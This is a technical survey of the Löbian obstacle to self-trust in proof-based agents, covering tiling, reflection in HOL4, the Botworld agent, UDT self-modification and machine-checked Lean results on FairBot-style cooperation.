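In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) attributes part of the problem to what the agent accepts as permission to act. In his first case, the agent has an assistant that only proves theorems. Even when the agent knows that the assistant has found a proof of A in the agent's own theory, the agent cannot conclude A without checking the proof line by line.

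For this case, it is enough to let the agent act on □A as well as on A. But this rule doesn't cover a proof of A ∨ □A, which should also be enough. It also doesn't solve the problem of delegation. If a successor acts only on proofs of S, its builder can prove only □S. An agent that builds the builder can prove only □□S, and so on. The agents can all use the same theory, but each new generation must follow a stricter rule than the last.

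Weaver also answers a question from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who asked whether a theory could prove ∀n A(n) whenever it proves ∀n □A(n), which states that each instance is provable. No consistent theory of the usual kind can. For PA, let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of ⊥". PA proves ∀n □A(n) by considering two cases. If n does not code such a proof, a finite check proves A(n). If n does, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). But ∀n A(n) is Con(PA), which PA cannot prove if it is consistent.

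Weaver's solution adds a predicate "assertible", meaning that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. In the theory, every sentence A implies "A is assertible", but there is no axiom for the converse, and the logic for sentences about assertibility is intuitionistic. The theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the theory doesn't allow the inference from "A is assertible" to A. Instead, the agent treats "A is assertible" as permission to do whatever A would permit. This rule is safe because, if the axioms of the underlying arithmetic are true, the theory never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible, but that argument is made outside the agent's theory.

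Delegation is even harder, because the agent must approve decisions that its successor has not made yet. Weaver suggests avoiding the problem by letting the successor think but not act. For successors that do act, he introduces constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … with κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1. Agent number i acts on a proof that its goal is assertible κᵢ times over ("it is assertible that it is assertible that …"). Natural numbers cannot decrease forever, but any finite set of these equations has a solution, so the theory is consistent. Weaver admits that this approach is nonstandard, and doubts that the problem has a standard solution as posed.

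### Trust with probabilities

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz replaced proof with probability in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They consider a function P that gives probabilities to sentences, including sentences about P. Their reflection principle states that, for any rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

So P assigns probability 1 to correct bounds on its own values, however tight, but not to their exact values. A sentence λ that means "P(λ) < 0.5" shows why it can't do both. If P(λ) were below 0.5, P would assign probability 1 to that fact and therefore to λ, so P(λ) would be 1. If P(λ) were above 0.5, P would assign probability 1 to λ being false, so P(λ) would be 0. Both cases are contradictions, so P(λ) must be exactly 0.5, and P therefore assigns probability 0.5 to the value being slightly lower.

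Christiano and his coauthors prove that such a P exists but do not give an algorithm for it. Fallenstein later showed that a version of the procrastination paradox can arise here too.

*Logical Induction* (Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm for a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to sentences and revises them every day, but the algorithm is far too slow to use. By definition, no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits from a logical inductor's probabilities while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such an inductor comes to trust its future beliefs. Roughly, given that it will later assign φ a probability above p, its current probability for φ is at least about p. For example, if it assigns a 30% chance to later giving a conjecture a probability above 0.9, it now assigns a probability of at least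 about 0.27 to both that happening and the conjecture being true.

The theorem uses a slightly blurred threshold instead of "above p", because sentences like λ would break an exact version. It holds only in the limit and gives no bound on how many days this takes. The inductor becomes increasingly confident that PA has no short proof of a contradiction, where "short" can mean any computable length that grows with n. This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, since high confidence is not proof. But the theorem covers only the inductor's beliefs, and a tiling result also has to cover how an agent acts on them.

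### Do real systems need such proofs?

Current AI systems don't prove that their successors are safe. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code to do better on programming tasks. The changes it has made to itself include a step for validating patches and a record of what it has already tried. Testing each new version is the obvious alternative to a proof for a system like this.

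One reply is that small risks add up. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance that a million rewrites introduce none is only about 37%. Tests also provide little evidence about situations they don't cover. These points show that an agent needs very strong evidence, but they don't show that the evidence must be a proof of everything its successor might do.

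*Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests an option between testing and proof, a program that revises its estimates when given heuristic arguments. Such a program might trust itself, in that an argument that "there is an argument that X is large" would already raise its estimate of X. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule this out, but nobody knows yet how such a program would work.

In the comments on *seeking collaborators*, a call for researchers to work on tiling, one reader suggests keeping part of the learning algorithm fixed so that the AI can't rewrite it. Abram Demski replies that an algorithm we don't understand could contain agents with their own views about self-improvement. But he agrees that the obstacle is less central than it once seemed. He has "lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling" because he thinks proving properties of the whole system is better than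 proving every action safe. On this view, the obstacle comes largely from the safety criterion that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff chose.

That seems right, since the argument depends on the agent needing □(b → S) → (b → S). But a new criterion must still give the agent a good reason to trust decisions it can't foresee, and this has required strong assumptions.

### Tiling for agents that maximise expected utility

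In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define an agent as trusting a later version of itself if it doesn't prefer to modify that version. They study two versions of updateless decision theory (UDT). Their first assumption is that an agent's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour, not on whether that behaviour results from self-modification.

The first version, UDT 1.1, chooses its whole policy at once. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is an equally good one that behaves the same way without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision, so it never has to trust a later one.

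The older version, UDT 1.0, chooses each action separately, which can go wrong when the choices have to match. Suppose we ask an agent twice to press a red or a green button. We erase its memory in between but tell it which round it is in. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red in the other round, it presses red in this one, and so it can end up with $5 instead of $10. It therefore has a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1.

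The theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore assumes that such coordination problems don't arise and that each self-modification changes the response to only one observation. Under these and a few other assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. It doesn't have to know what it will do later, only that it will follow the same rule, which is the kind of trust that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were looking for.

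The most demanding assumption is that the agent values a later choice it doesn't yet know at least as highly as if it already knew what the best choice was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The agent must also reason about its own expectations in ways that may not always be possible. They describe their results as mathematical sketches.

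Logical induction might make the agent more realistic, but there are two difficulties in using it. First, UDT follows the policy that looks best according to its initial beliefs, and a logical inductor's initial beliefs can be almost anything. Second, UDT must consider every set of beliefs it might have later, but on any given day a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a full description of its later beliefs is too large to be one of them. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that deals with the second difficulty, but the first is still open.

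Proofs may still have a role in tiling. In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor suggests asking for a proof that there will be safety proofs in the future, instead of a direct proof of safety. Demski expects Löb-like arguments to matter for cooperation between agents, and hopes to base them on Payor's lemma instead of Löb's theorem.

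## What did the attempt to build self-trust in the HOL4 proof assistant achieve?

Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar tried to implement one of the ways around the Löbian obstacle in the proof assistant HOL4. Their 2015 paper, *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, describes a tool that proves □φ → φ for almost any statement φ, where □ stands for provability in higher-order logic (HOL), the logic of HOL4. By Löb's theorem, the tool needs an extra assumption, so they assume that a type of enormous size exists. They also found a version that a series of successors can use. They planned to build a robot in a toy world that would use the tool to approve its own successor, but did not finish building it.

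### HOL inside HOL

HOL can quantify over functions and sets as well as numbers. Its expressions are variables, constants, functions, and applications of a function to an argument. Every expression has a type, such as num for numbers or bool for truth values, and a statement is an expression of type bool. Types can contain type variables, so a single theorem can cover lists with any type of element. In the usual interpretation, each type is a nonempty set, and each expression of that type is an element of the set.

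In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues defined the expressions, proof rules and interpretation of HOL inside HOL4. Fallenstein and Kumar call the logic of HOL4 "outer HOL" and the copy defined inside it "inner HOL". Inner HOL has the rules of HOL Light, which differ from those of HOL4, but one can translate between the two.

Substitution caused trouble, as it had in Paulson's work. Two different HOL variables can have the same name if their types differ. For example, a function might take an x of type A and then an x of type bool, and return the first. If we replace A with bool everywhere, the two variables become the same, and the function returns the second argument. A correct definition of substitution has to rename one of the variables first.

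Kumar and colleagues needed a universe of sets to interpret inner HOL. They represented this universe by a type variable µ and assumed that it has a membership relation satisfying the usual axioms for subsets, power sets, unions and pairs, and that sets with the same elements are equal. They then proved that the rules of inner HOL are sound, meaning that every statement inner HOL proves is true in all its models.

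Soundness alone doesn't imply consistency, because soundness holds trivially if there are no models. Outer HOL cannot prove that inner HOL has a model, since outer HOL would then prove its own consistency. The obstacle is HOL's axiom of infinity, which requires an infinite set. For HOL without that axiom, Kumar and colleagues could prove consistency by treating numbers as finite sets, using the same binary coding as the Lean project. They made the existence of an infinite set an explicit assumption of the theorems that need it.

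### From a statement to its code and back

If inner HOL proves the code of φ, soundness implies that the code is true in every model. Concluding φ itself also requires a model where the code of φ has the same meaning as φ. HOL has no function from statements to their codes, because two statements with the same truth value are equal in HOL but can have different codes. The tool therefore proves the correspondence separately for each statement.

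One of Fallenstein and Kumar's examples is

∀t (0 ≠ Suc t),

which means that 0 is not a successor. The tool handles it as follows.

1. It converts the statement into a syntax tree. The part Suc t becomes `Comb (Const "Suc" (Fun Num Num)) (Var "t" Num)`, meaning that the constant Suc, a function from numbers to numbers, applies to the variable t.
2. It represents every number by a different element of µ. It represents Suc by the set of pairs that matches the element for n with the element for n + 1. Two fixed elements represent true and false.
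3. It works out the meaning of the syntax tree from the smallest parts up. The code of t means the element for t, and the code of Suc means the set of pairs, so the code of Suc t means the element for Suc t.
4. At the top of the tree, it obtains a theorem that the code of the whole statement means true exactly when ∀t (0 ≠ Suc t).
5. By soundness, if inner HOL proves the code, then the code means true. By step 4, the statement holds.

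Fallenstein and Kumar call the theorems in steps 3 and 4 certificate theorems. At first, these theorems assume that the model interprets each constant correctly, for example that it interprets Suc as the set of pairs (n, n + 1). The tool then constructs such a model by repeating the user's definitions in inner HOL one at a time.

Type variables made this harder. A constant that applies to lists of any type needs a separate interpretation for each type, so the model must keep the types distinct. The tool does this by labeling each element it chooses with its type. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) calls such problems with polymorphism the most important difficulties that the earlier theory had not made obvious. The tool has about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proofs, all public in the *hol-reflection* repository.

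### The large-cardinal assumption

The final theorem for the example is

if µ is strongly inaccessible and larger than the type of individuals, then □(∀t (0 ≠ Suc t)) → ∀t (0 ≠ Suc t).

The individuals are HOL's basic infinite type. A set is strongly inaccessible if

- it is uncountable,
- the power set of any smaller set is also smaller than it,
- it is not a union of smaller sets, unless there are at least as many of them as it has elements.

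The natural numbers meet the last two conditions, because a finite set has a finite power set and a finite union of finite sets is finite. A strongly inaccessible set must meet the same conditions for infinite sets. Fallenstein and Kumar proved that if such a set exists, so does the universe of sets they need. This assumption is stronger than necessary, but set theorists have long studied it, so it is easier to assess than a new list of axioms.

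HOL can prove that 0 is not a successor without the assumption. But the tool also works on false statements. If φ is ⊥, the result states that HOL is consistent. So HOL, if consistent, cannot prove that any of its types is large enough to serve as µ.

The statement φ also must not mention µ, because the tool would then require µ to be smaller than itself. Outer HOL can therefore assume a strongly inaccessible type to trust inner HOL, but proofs in inner HOL can't use the same assumption. An agent could trust a successor this way, but only one with a weaker theory, as in the chain from PA+2 to PA.

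### Model polymorphism

To let the successors use the same theory, Fallenstein and Kumar count nested cardinals. LCA(0) means that µ is at least as large as the type of individuals. LCA(n + 1) means that µ is strongly inaccessible and has a smaller subset for which LCA(n) holds. LCA(1) is therefore the assumption in the previous example, and LCA(3) requires three strongly inaccessible sizes, one inside another. The tool proves the following for a property φ(t) without type variables:

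if HOL proves ∀t (LCA(t) → φ(t)), then ∀t (LCA(t + 1) → φ(t)).

The method is called model polymorphism because the proof may use a different model of inner HOL for each t. It closely resembles parametric polymorphism, where a proof about κ gives a conclusion about κ − 1. Here κ is the number of nested cardinals.

Fallenstein and Kumar illustrate its use with an operating system that can replace itself. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any versions it permits, behave safely through t updates. The first version, v₀, installs v only if it receives a proof of

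∀t (LCA(t) → Safe(t, v)).

We can show that v₀ meets this condition too.

1. Suppose we have verified everything in v₀ except its update mechanism. This gives Safe(0, v₀).
2. If v₀ installs v, then HOL proves the condition for v. By model polymorphism, LCA(t + 1) → Safe(t, v).
3. If every version that v₀ can install is safe through t updates, then v₀ is safe through t + 1. So LCA(t + 1) → Safe(t + 1, v₀).
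4. Steps 1 and 3 together give ∀t (LCA(t) → Safe(t, v₀)).

Relying on a proof uses up one cardinal and installing the new version uses up one update, so the same condition works for every version. A later version can change the update mechanism, provided it comes with a proof of the condition.

To conclude that v₀ is safe through any number of updates, we must accept LCA(t) for every t. These assumptions all hold in some model of HOL if a Mahlo cardinal exists, which is a much stronger assumption than the existence of one strongly inaccessible cardinal. If HOL could refute LCA(1), the condition would hold trivially for every t above 0. The system would then install any version that provably behaves well until its first update, no matter what updates that version permits.

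A system can avoid these assumptions if it doesn't need a stronger logic. The theorem prover Milawa can replace its entire proof checker, but only with one proved to accept only statements the old checker could prove. Milawa therefore doesn't have to prove that its own theorems are true. Fallenstein and Kumar suggested a version for HOL that would instead require a proof that the new checker accepts only true statements, but left it to future work.

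### The Botworld agent

Botworld is a cellular automaton, a grid that changes step by step according to fixed rules, with robots that can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram each other. MIRI released it as a Haskell program to study agents that are part of their environment and can modify themselves. A Future of Life Institute grant page, *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, lists a recommended $36,750 for a toy model of such agents. In slides with the same title, Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) describe the task as building a Botworld agent that can turn itself into a provably safe agent with the same architecture. "Safe" could mean, for example, that a certain robot survives.

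The agent consists of a suggester, which can be complicated and unreliable, and a simple verifier. On each turn it does the following.

1. It runs a default program, which returns an action and a program for the next turn.
2. It runs the suggester, which may return a different action and program, with a proof that they lead to at least as much utility as the default.
3. If the verifier accepts the proof, the agent follows the suggestion. Otherwise it follows the default.

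Since each choice includes a program for the next turn, rewriting itself is an ordinary move for this agent.

The proof in step 2 has to compare two choices, though the agent will make only one. Kumar and Fallenstein use a state of Botworld with a hole in place of the agent's choice, and the proof compares the results of filling the hole with each choice. This avoids the implications that cause the five-and-ten problem, because a proof that the agent won't make a choice doesn't determine what happens when that choice fills the hole.

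By 2017 Kumar and Fallenstein had specified Botworld in HOL4 as a function from each state to the next. Its robots ran programs in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. Kumar and Fallenstein had also designed the agent and proved part of its correctness. Their library for model polymorphism was unfinished, and so was Candle, the verified theorem prover whose logic the agent's proofs would use.

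They reported two main difficulties. First, the agent has to run a suggester that it receives as data. CakeML did not yet have a verified way to do this, so they copied the suggester's code into the agent's program. Second, the suggester's proofs need their own copies of Botworld, the utility function and the machinery for model polymorphism, defined in inner HOL, and the reflection tool's running time grew faster than the number of definitions. They had begun a new version that treats as many definitions as possible as axioms.

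Kumar and Fallenstein still thought the agent was possible, but estimated that it would take four person-years, on top of the more than 25 already spent on the software it needed. By then, their goal had become finding out how far theorem provers were from supporting such an agent. Kumar described the multi-step theorem as a massive undertaking in an interview with Creighton (2019), *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*. He said the team had built much of the infrastructure and learned what a prototype would require.

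### What was proved and what came next

The project turned the logical core of the self-trust argument into checked theorems, but it did not check a complete argument for any particular agent:

| Part of the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| Whatever HOL proves is true in all its models | checked |
| HOL has a suitable model | assumed, through a large cardinal |
| φ and its code have the same meaning | checked for each φ by the tool |
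| A proof with LCA(t) gives a conclusion with LCA(t + 1) | checked for each property by the tool |
| LCA(t) holds for every t | assumed |
| The operating system meets its own condition | argued on paper |
| The Botworld agent works correctly | partly proved |

The project showed that the pen-and-paper idea works in a proof assistant, and that the amount of engineering was a bigger problem than the logic. The checked results don't remove the Löbian obstacle, however. Justifying trust in HOL's proofs from within HOL requires an assumption that HOL can't prove, so whoever builds the first agent has to accept that assumption on other grounds.

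Other researchers have continued the work on HOL inside HOL. Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach's *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* builds on Kumar and colleagues' definitions to formalize a version of HOL where one constant can have different definitions at different types. Candle is now finished. According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, Candle's correctness proof extends to the machine code, and Candle runs the CakeML compiler internally to execute what the user types. Running new code like this is close to what the Botworld agent needed for its suggester.

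Nobody seems to have finished the agent. In 2019 Kumar suggested logical inductors as another possible way to solve the self-trust problem. Amin argues more generally, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, that self-modifying programs should have to supply proofs with their modifications. The closest follow-up is emberian's repository *svenvs*, which uses LCA in a design where Candle approves self-modifications, but it still assumes the reflection step for a successor with a stronger logic.

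## How much of the work on proof-based agents has been machine-checked?

Proof assistants have checked that two FairBots cooperate, whether their proof searches are limited or unlimited, and have proved the outcomes of most matches between a dozen simple agents. Almost none of the results about bad choices or trust in successors have been machine-checked. Most of the checking happened in 2026, when two Lean libraries of proof-based agents appeared. Duclaux and colleagues wrote one for agents with limited searches, using Saitou and Noguchi's logic library. According to Duclaux and colleagues, the other, A. M. Berns's *ModalAgents*, covers the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues, whose searches are unlimited.

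### An audit of the main claims

On 4 December 2026, four web searches and two arXiv searches covered FairBot, PrudentBot, modal agents, open-source game theory and Berns's library. They found the two Lean libraries, an earlier workshop paper by most of Duclaux's team, and Gross and colleagues' Agda proofs, but may have missed other work. The searches left out the Archive of Formal Proofs, which collects Isabelle proofs. They also did not cover Payor's lemma, the five-and-ten problem or tiling, so machine-checked versions of those results may exist.

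The table uses four grades: checked in a proof assistant, computed by an unverified program, proved in a reviewed paper, and argued only in a report or post. Preprints count as reports.

| Claim | Source | Logical ingredients | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two FairBots with unlimited searches cooperate | Barasz and colleagues | D1, D2, Löb's theorem | checked, from the agents' formulas |
| Outcomes of other matches between modal agents | Barasz and colleagues | fixed points, chain of worlds, consistency | computed; Berns's library may cover some |
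| No agent of rank 0 can replace PrudentBot | Barasz and colleagues | GL | report |
| Bounded Löb's theorem | Critch | D1–D3 with proof lengths, diagonal lemma with a parameter | checked for t(k) = k; reviewed paper for other t |
| Two FairBots with limited searches cooperate | Critch | bounded Löb's theorem | checked, for programs |
| Agents with different code and limits cooperate | Critch | bounded Löb's theorem for other t | reviewed paper |
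| FairBot defects against CupodBot, which cooperates | Duclaux and colleagues | symmetry between the moves, soundness | checked |
| Populations of programs come to cooperate | Duclaux and colleagues | outcomes of all matches | computed, mostly from checked outcomes |
| Agents that use Payor's lemma cooperate | Critch | D1, D2 | post |
| A proof can make an agent take $5 instead of $10 | Demski and Garrabrant; Benson-Tilsen | Löb's theorem | report |
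| Modal UDT is optimal on extensional problems | forum posts | fixed points, PA+n | post |
| An agent cannot approve a successor with the same theory | Yudkowsky and Herreshoff | Löb's theorem | report |
| Model polymorphism | Fallenstein and Kumar | soundness of HOL, large cardinals | checked separately for each property |
| UDT agents don't prefer to modify themselves | Demski and colleagues | assumptions about expected utility | report |

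The table leaves out Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake*, which uses Lean to study a wrapper that holds AI agents to what they have attested. Those agents are opaque to each other and don't search for proofs.

Several of the unchecked claims need little more than Löb's theorem, which has been proved in Lean for PA. Checking them also requires a formal definition of the agent, which is still missing.

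### What an outcome calculator computes

Barasz and Herreshoff wrote a Haskell program that computes who cooperates with whom among modal agents. A program of this kind can work up the chain of worlds from world 0. Once □A is false at one world, it stays false at all higher ones, because they point to all the same worlds and more. An agent's move can therefore change only finitely many times, as *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* notes.

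The truth values of the boxes at one world determine the moves there, and these moves determine the truth values of the boxes at the next world. Once no box changes from one world to the next, none will change again, so the program can stop. A match whose rules contain m different boxed formulas, including those of third parties such as DefectBot, therefore settles by world m at the latest.

The output is not a proof, because the program might contain a mistake and nothing checks its steps. Even a correct program only computes what happens on the chain. Drawing a conclusion about PA also requires the soundness of GL and, for most claims that an agent defects, the consistency of PA or a stronger theory. Each run covers a single match, so no number of runs would show that PrudentBot is unexploitable.

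A verified calculator would remove the first two problems. It would be a Lean function with a proof that its answer is correct for every pair of modal agents, so each run in Lean would yield a theorem. The existing library has Kripke models, the fixed-point theorem and the soundness of GL in arithmetic. The consistency assumptions would become theorems too, because Lean can prove that the natural numbers satisfy PA's axioms.

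### From FairBot's formula to a program

The proof that two FairBots cooperate starts from sentences A and B for which PA proves A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. Beyond these equivalences, it needs only D1, D2 and Löb's theorem, which are all in Saitou and Noguchi's abstract layer. The proof should take a few dozen lines of Lean at most.

However, the two equivalences also hold if A and B are both 0 = 0. PA proves 0 = 0, and by D1 it proves □(0 = 0), so the two sentences are provably equivalent. The theorem is about any sentences that fit the equations, and it doesn't yet say anything about a program. To apply it to FairBot's source code, one also needs

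1. a programming language with an instruction that searches for proofs, and a way for a program to refer to its own code and its opponent's,
2. an evaluator, which defines what move a program makes,
3. an arithmetical formula Plays(p, q, a), which means that program p makes move a against program q,
4. a proof that this formula agrees with the evaluator,
5. a proof inside PA that FairBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot.

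If the proof search is unlimited, the evaluator also has to allow for programs that never stop, because FairBot can cooperate once it finds a proof but searches forever if there is none.

The package page for Saitou and Noguchi's library, *Foundation*, lists no results about agents, so these five items have to come from elsewhere. The Agda proof of mutual cooperation lacks the five items. Duclaux and colleagues say that Berns's library has no evaluator, which suggests that its results are also about formulas.

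Their own library has all five for limited searches. Its programs can search for proofs, simulate other programs, and test whether the opponent is a particular program. Two programs that simulate each other might never stop, so the evaluator takes a number, called fuel, that limits how long it runs. A program makes a move if the evaluator returns that move for some amount of fuel.

Nobody runs these programs, because searching for a proof of at most k symbols, though finite, would take far too long. Instead, the team proves in Lean what the search would find. A FairBot written in Python would need a further proof that its code behaves the same way as the Lean program.

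### Checking the bounded theorem

Critch's proof assumes that the formal system is efficient in several ways. Duclaux and colleagues instead fixed a particular system, called S, and proved the properties they needed. S is PA with two extra constants for the moves, and the length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. In the checked version of bounded Löb's theorem, if S proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k from some point on, then for every large enough k it proves p(k) in at most k symbols. This is Critch's theorem for t(k) = k, the case that avoids the condition missing from his general statement. It implies that two copies of FairBotₖ, which the library calls DupocBot, cooperate for large k.

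D3 was again the hardest part. Critch expected that turning a proof of n characters into a proof that it exists would multiply its length by at most a constant. The Lean proof establishes only a polynomial bound of degree 16, and this took 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines. The weaker bound is enough because the argument applies D3 only to proofs whose length is at most a power of lg k, and every power of lg k is eventually smaller than k. But even without any constants, (lg k)¹⁶ is larger than k until k passes 10³². The real threshold for cooperation may be much lower, but the checked proof doesn't show that.

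The result about FairBot and CupodBot depends on how the team defined S. An axiom states that one of the two constants is 0 and the other is 1, but not which is which. Swapping the constants throughout a proof therefore gives another proof of the same length. Swapping the moves in FairBot's source code gives CupodBot's. So when the two play each other with the same limit, either both find the proof they are looking for or neither does, and in both cases they make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit is.

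For this to work, exchanging the constants must also correctly change the sentences that mention programs. A sentence would normally refer to a program by writing out its code number, but the exchange leaves numbers unchanged, so the library refers to programs by terms that contain the constants. In a proof system without this symmetry, the match would need a different argument.

The project also found, on paper, an error in an example from Critch and colleagues, in which DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and for large k it defects against every program. Let p be the sentence that DIMCID defects and q the sentence that its opponent does. The conditional DIMCID tries to prove is equivalent to p ∨ q, which follows from p. A proof of p a few symbols shorter than the length limit would therefore make DIMCID defect, so by bounded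 Löb's theorem p is provable, whatever the opponent does.

The five-and-ten problem works the same way. The result about DIMCID also determines the outcome of its match with FairBot, which Critch and colleagues had left open. DIMCID defects, so FairBot finds no proof that DIMCID cooperates, and it defects too.

### A hard case: PrudentBot with a limited search

The unlimited PrudentBot uses PA+1 to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. The version in the Lean library runs both searches in S with the same limit k. Lean has checked that this version defects against CooperateBot for large k, but not whether it cooperates with FairBot or with itself.

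FairBotₖ defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof of at most k symbols that DefectBot cooperates. PrudentBot must prove that this search fails, also in at most k symbols. Such a proof doesn't always exist, as Duclaux and colleagues show with a program called AntiBot. Playing against itself, AntiBot searches for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it defects. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and S would have proved something false. So the search fails and AntiBot defects, but S has no proof of this within k symbols.

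PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate with each other if PrudentBot finds a short enough proof, and otherwise both defect. If PrudentBot found one, S could prove in about n symbols that S has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols. S can always prove this by checking every possible proof, but that takes far more than n symbols. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the shortest proof has at least n^ε symbols for some ε greater than 0, which doesn't rule out a length of about n. Duclaux and colleagues know of no result that settles whether a proof that short exists.

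A machine-checked proof that the bounded PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot would therefore need everything on FairBot's list, plus the solution to an open problem about proof length. One could instead give PrudentBot's second search a much larger limit, so that it could check every string and confirm that FairBot's search fails. That would be a different agent, and its outcomes would need their own proofs.

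The same question affects other matches. The library's main table covers twelve programs, which form 78 pairs. Proofs checked in Lean settle the outcome for 69 of them and show how the outcome for the other nine depends on whether a search succeeds. One of the nine is CupodBot against CIMCIC, another match that Critch and colleagues left open.

The population simulations needed a definite outcome for every pair, so the team assumed that no search finds a proof of this kind. Under that assumption, every population of the eight main programs reached full cooperation, compared with 95.9% under the opposite assumption. Ordinary software ran the simulations, and Lean did not check them.

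### Who wrote the proofs and who checked the definitions

Saitou and Noguchi proved their main theorems themselves before Claude wrote proofs for their project. Within a year, work on agents had also gone from human-written proofs to AI-written ones. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026), the earlier workshop paper, covers nine programs, which form 45 pairs. People proved the outcomes in Lean, and an AI system then proved 40 of the 45 again by itself. The system can also start from a description of a strategy in ordinary language. A person then still has to check that the Lean program matches the description, because Lean would accept a correct theorem about the wrong program. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to work in the field, gives the address of the code.

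AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the later library's Lean code. The library took about two months to write and contains about 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Duclaux and colleagues report that it has no gaps and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The software enforces a fixed format for each outcome theorem, so an AI agent can't make its task easier by quietly changing the statement.

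Readers can rely on the results without reading the proofs, but they have to trust Lean, the library by Saitou and Noguchi, and ten definitions, including those of proof length, □ₖ, the codes of programs and the evaluator. The team designed the definitions and collected them in one file for readers. The paper doesn't mention an outside review of the definitions, which would be more useful than another check of the proofs.

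### How much work remains

Payor's lemma should be the easiest addition, since its proof is short and uses only D1 and D2. Applying it to agents also requires a formal version of the agents' rule.

The core of the five-and-ten proof is also short, because by Löb's theorem PA proves the spurious sentence φ if it proves □φ → φ. Deriving □φ → φ from an actual agent's source code would take longer. The programs in the existing library can only cooperate or defect, and they don't use payoffs. The library would need a universe program that returns a number and an agent that goes through the nine possible pairs of payoffs. Benson-Tilsen's theorem would take more work still, because it covers every search order.

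A machine-checked proof of the optimality theorem for modal UDT could build on a verified outcome calculator. It would also need a definition of extensional decision problems and a proof that PA+n settles the outcome of every action for large enough n.

Tiling would take the most work. The obstacle follows quickly from Löb's theorem once one has defined an agent that acts only on proofs of safety. A working agent that avoids the obstacle needs verified software as well as logic. Kumar and Fallenstein estimated in 2017 that theirs would take another four person-years. AI agents can now write long Lean proofs in weeks, so the proofs would probably take less time today. People would still have to decide what "safe" means for the agent's world and check that the definitions express it.
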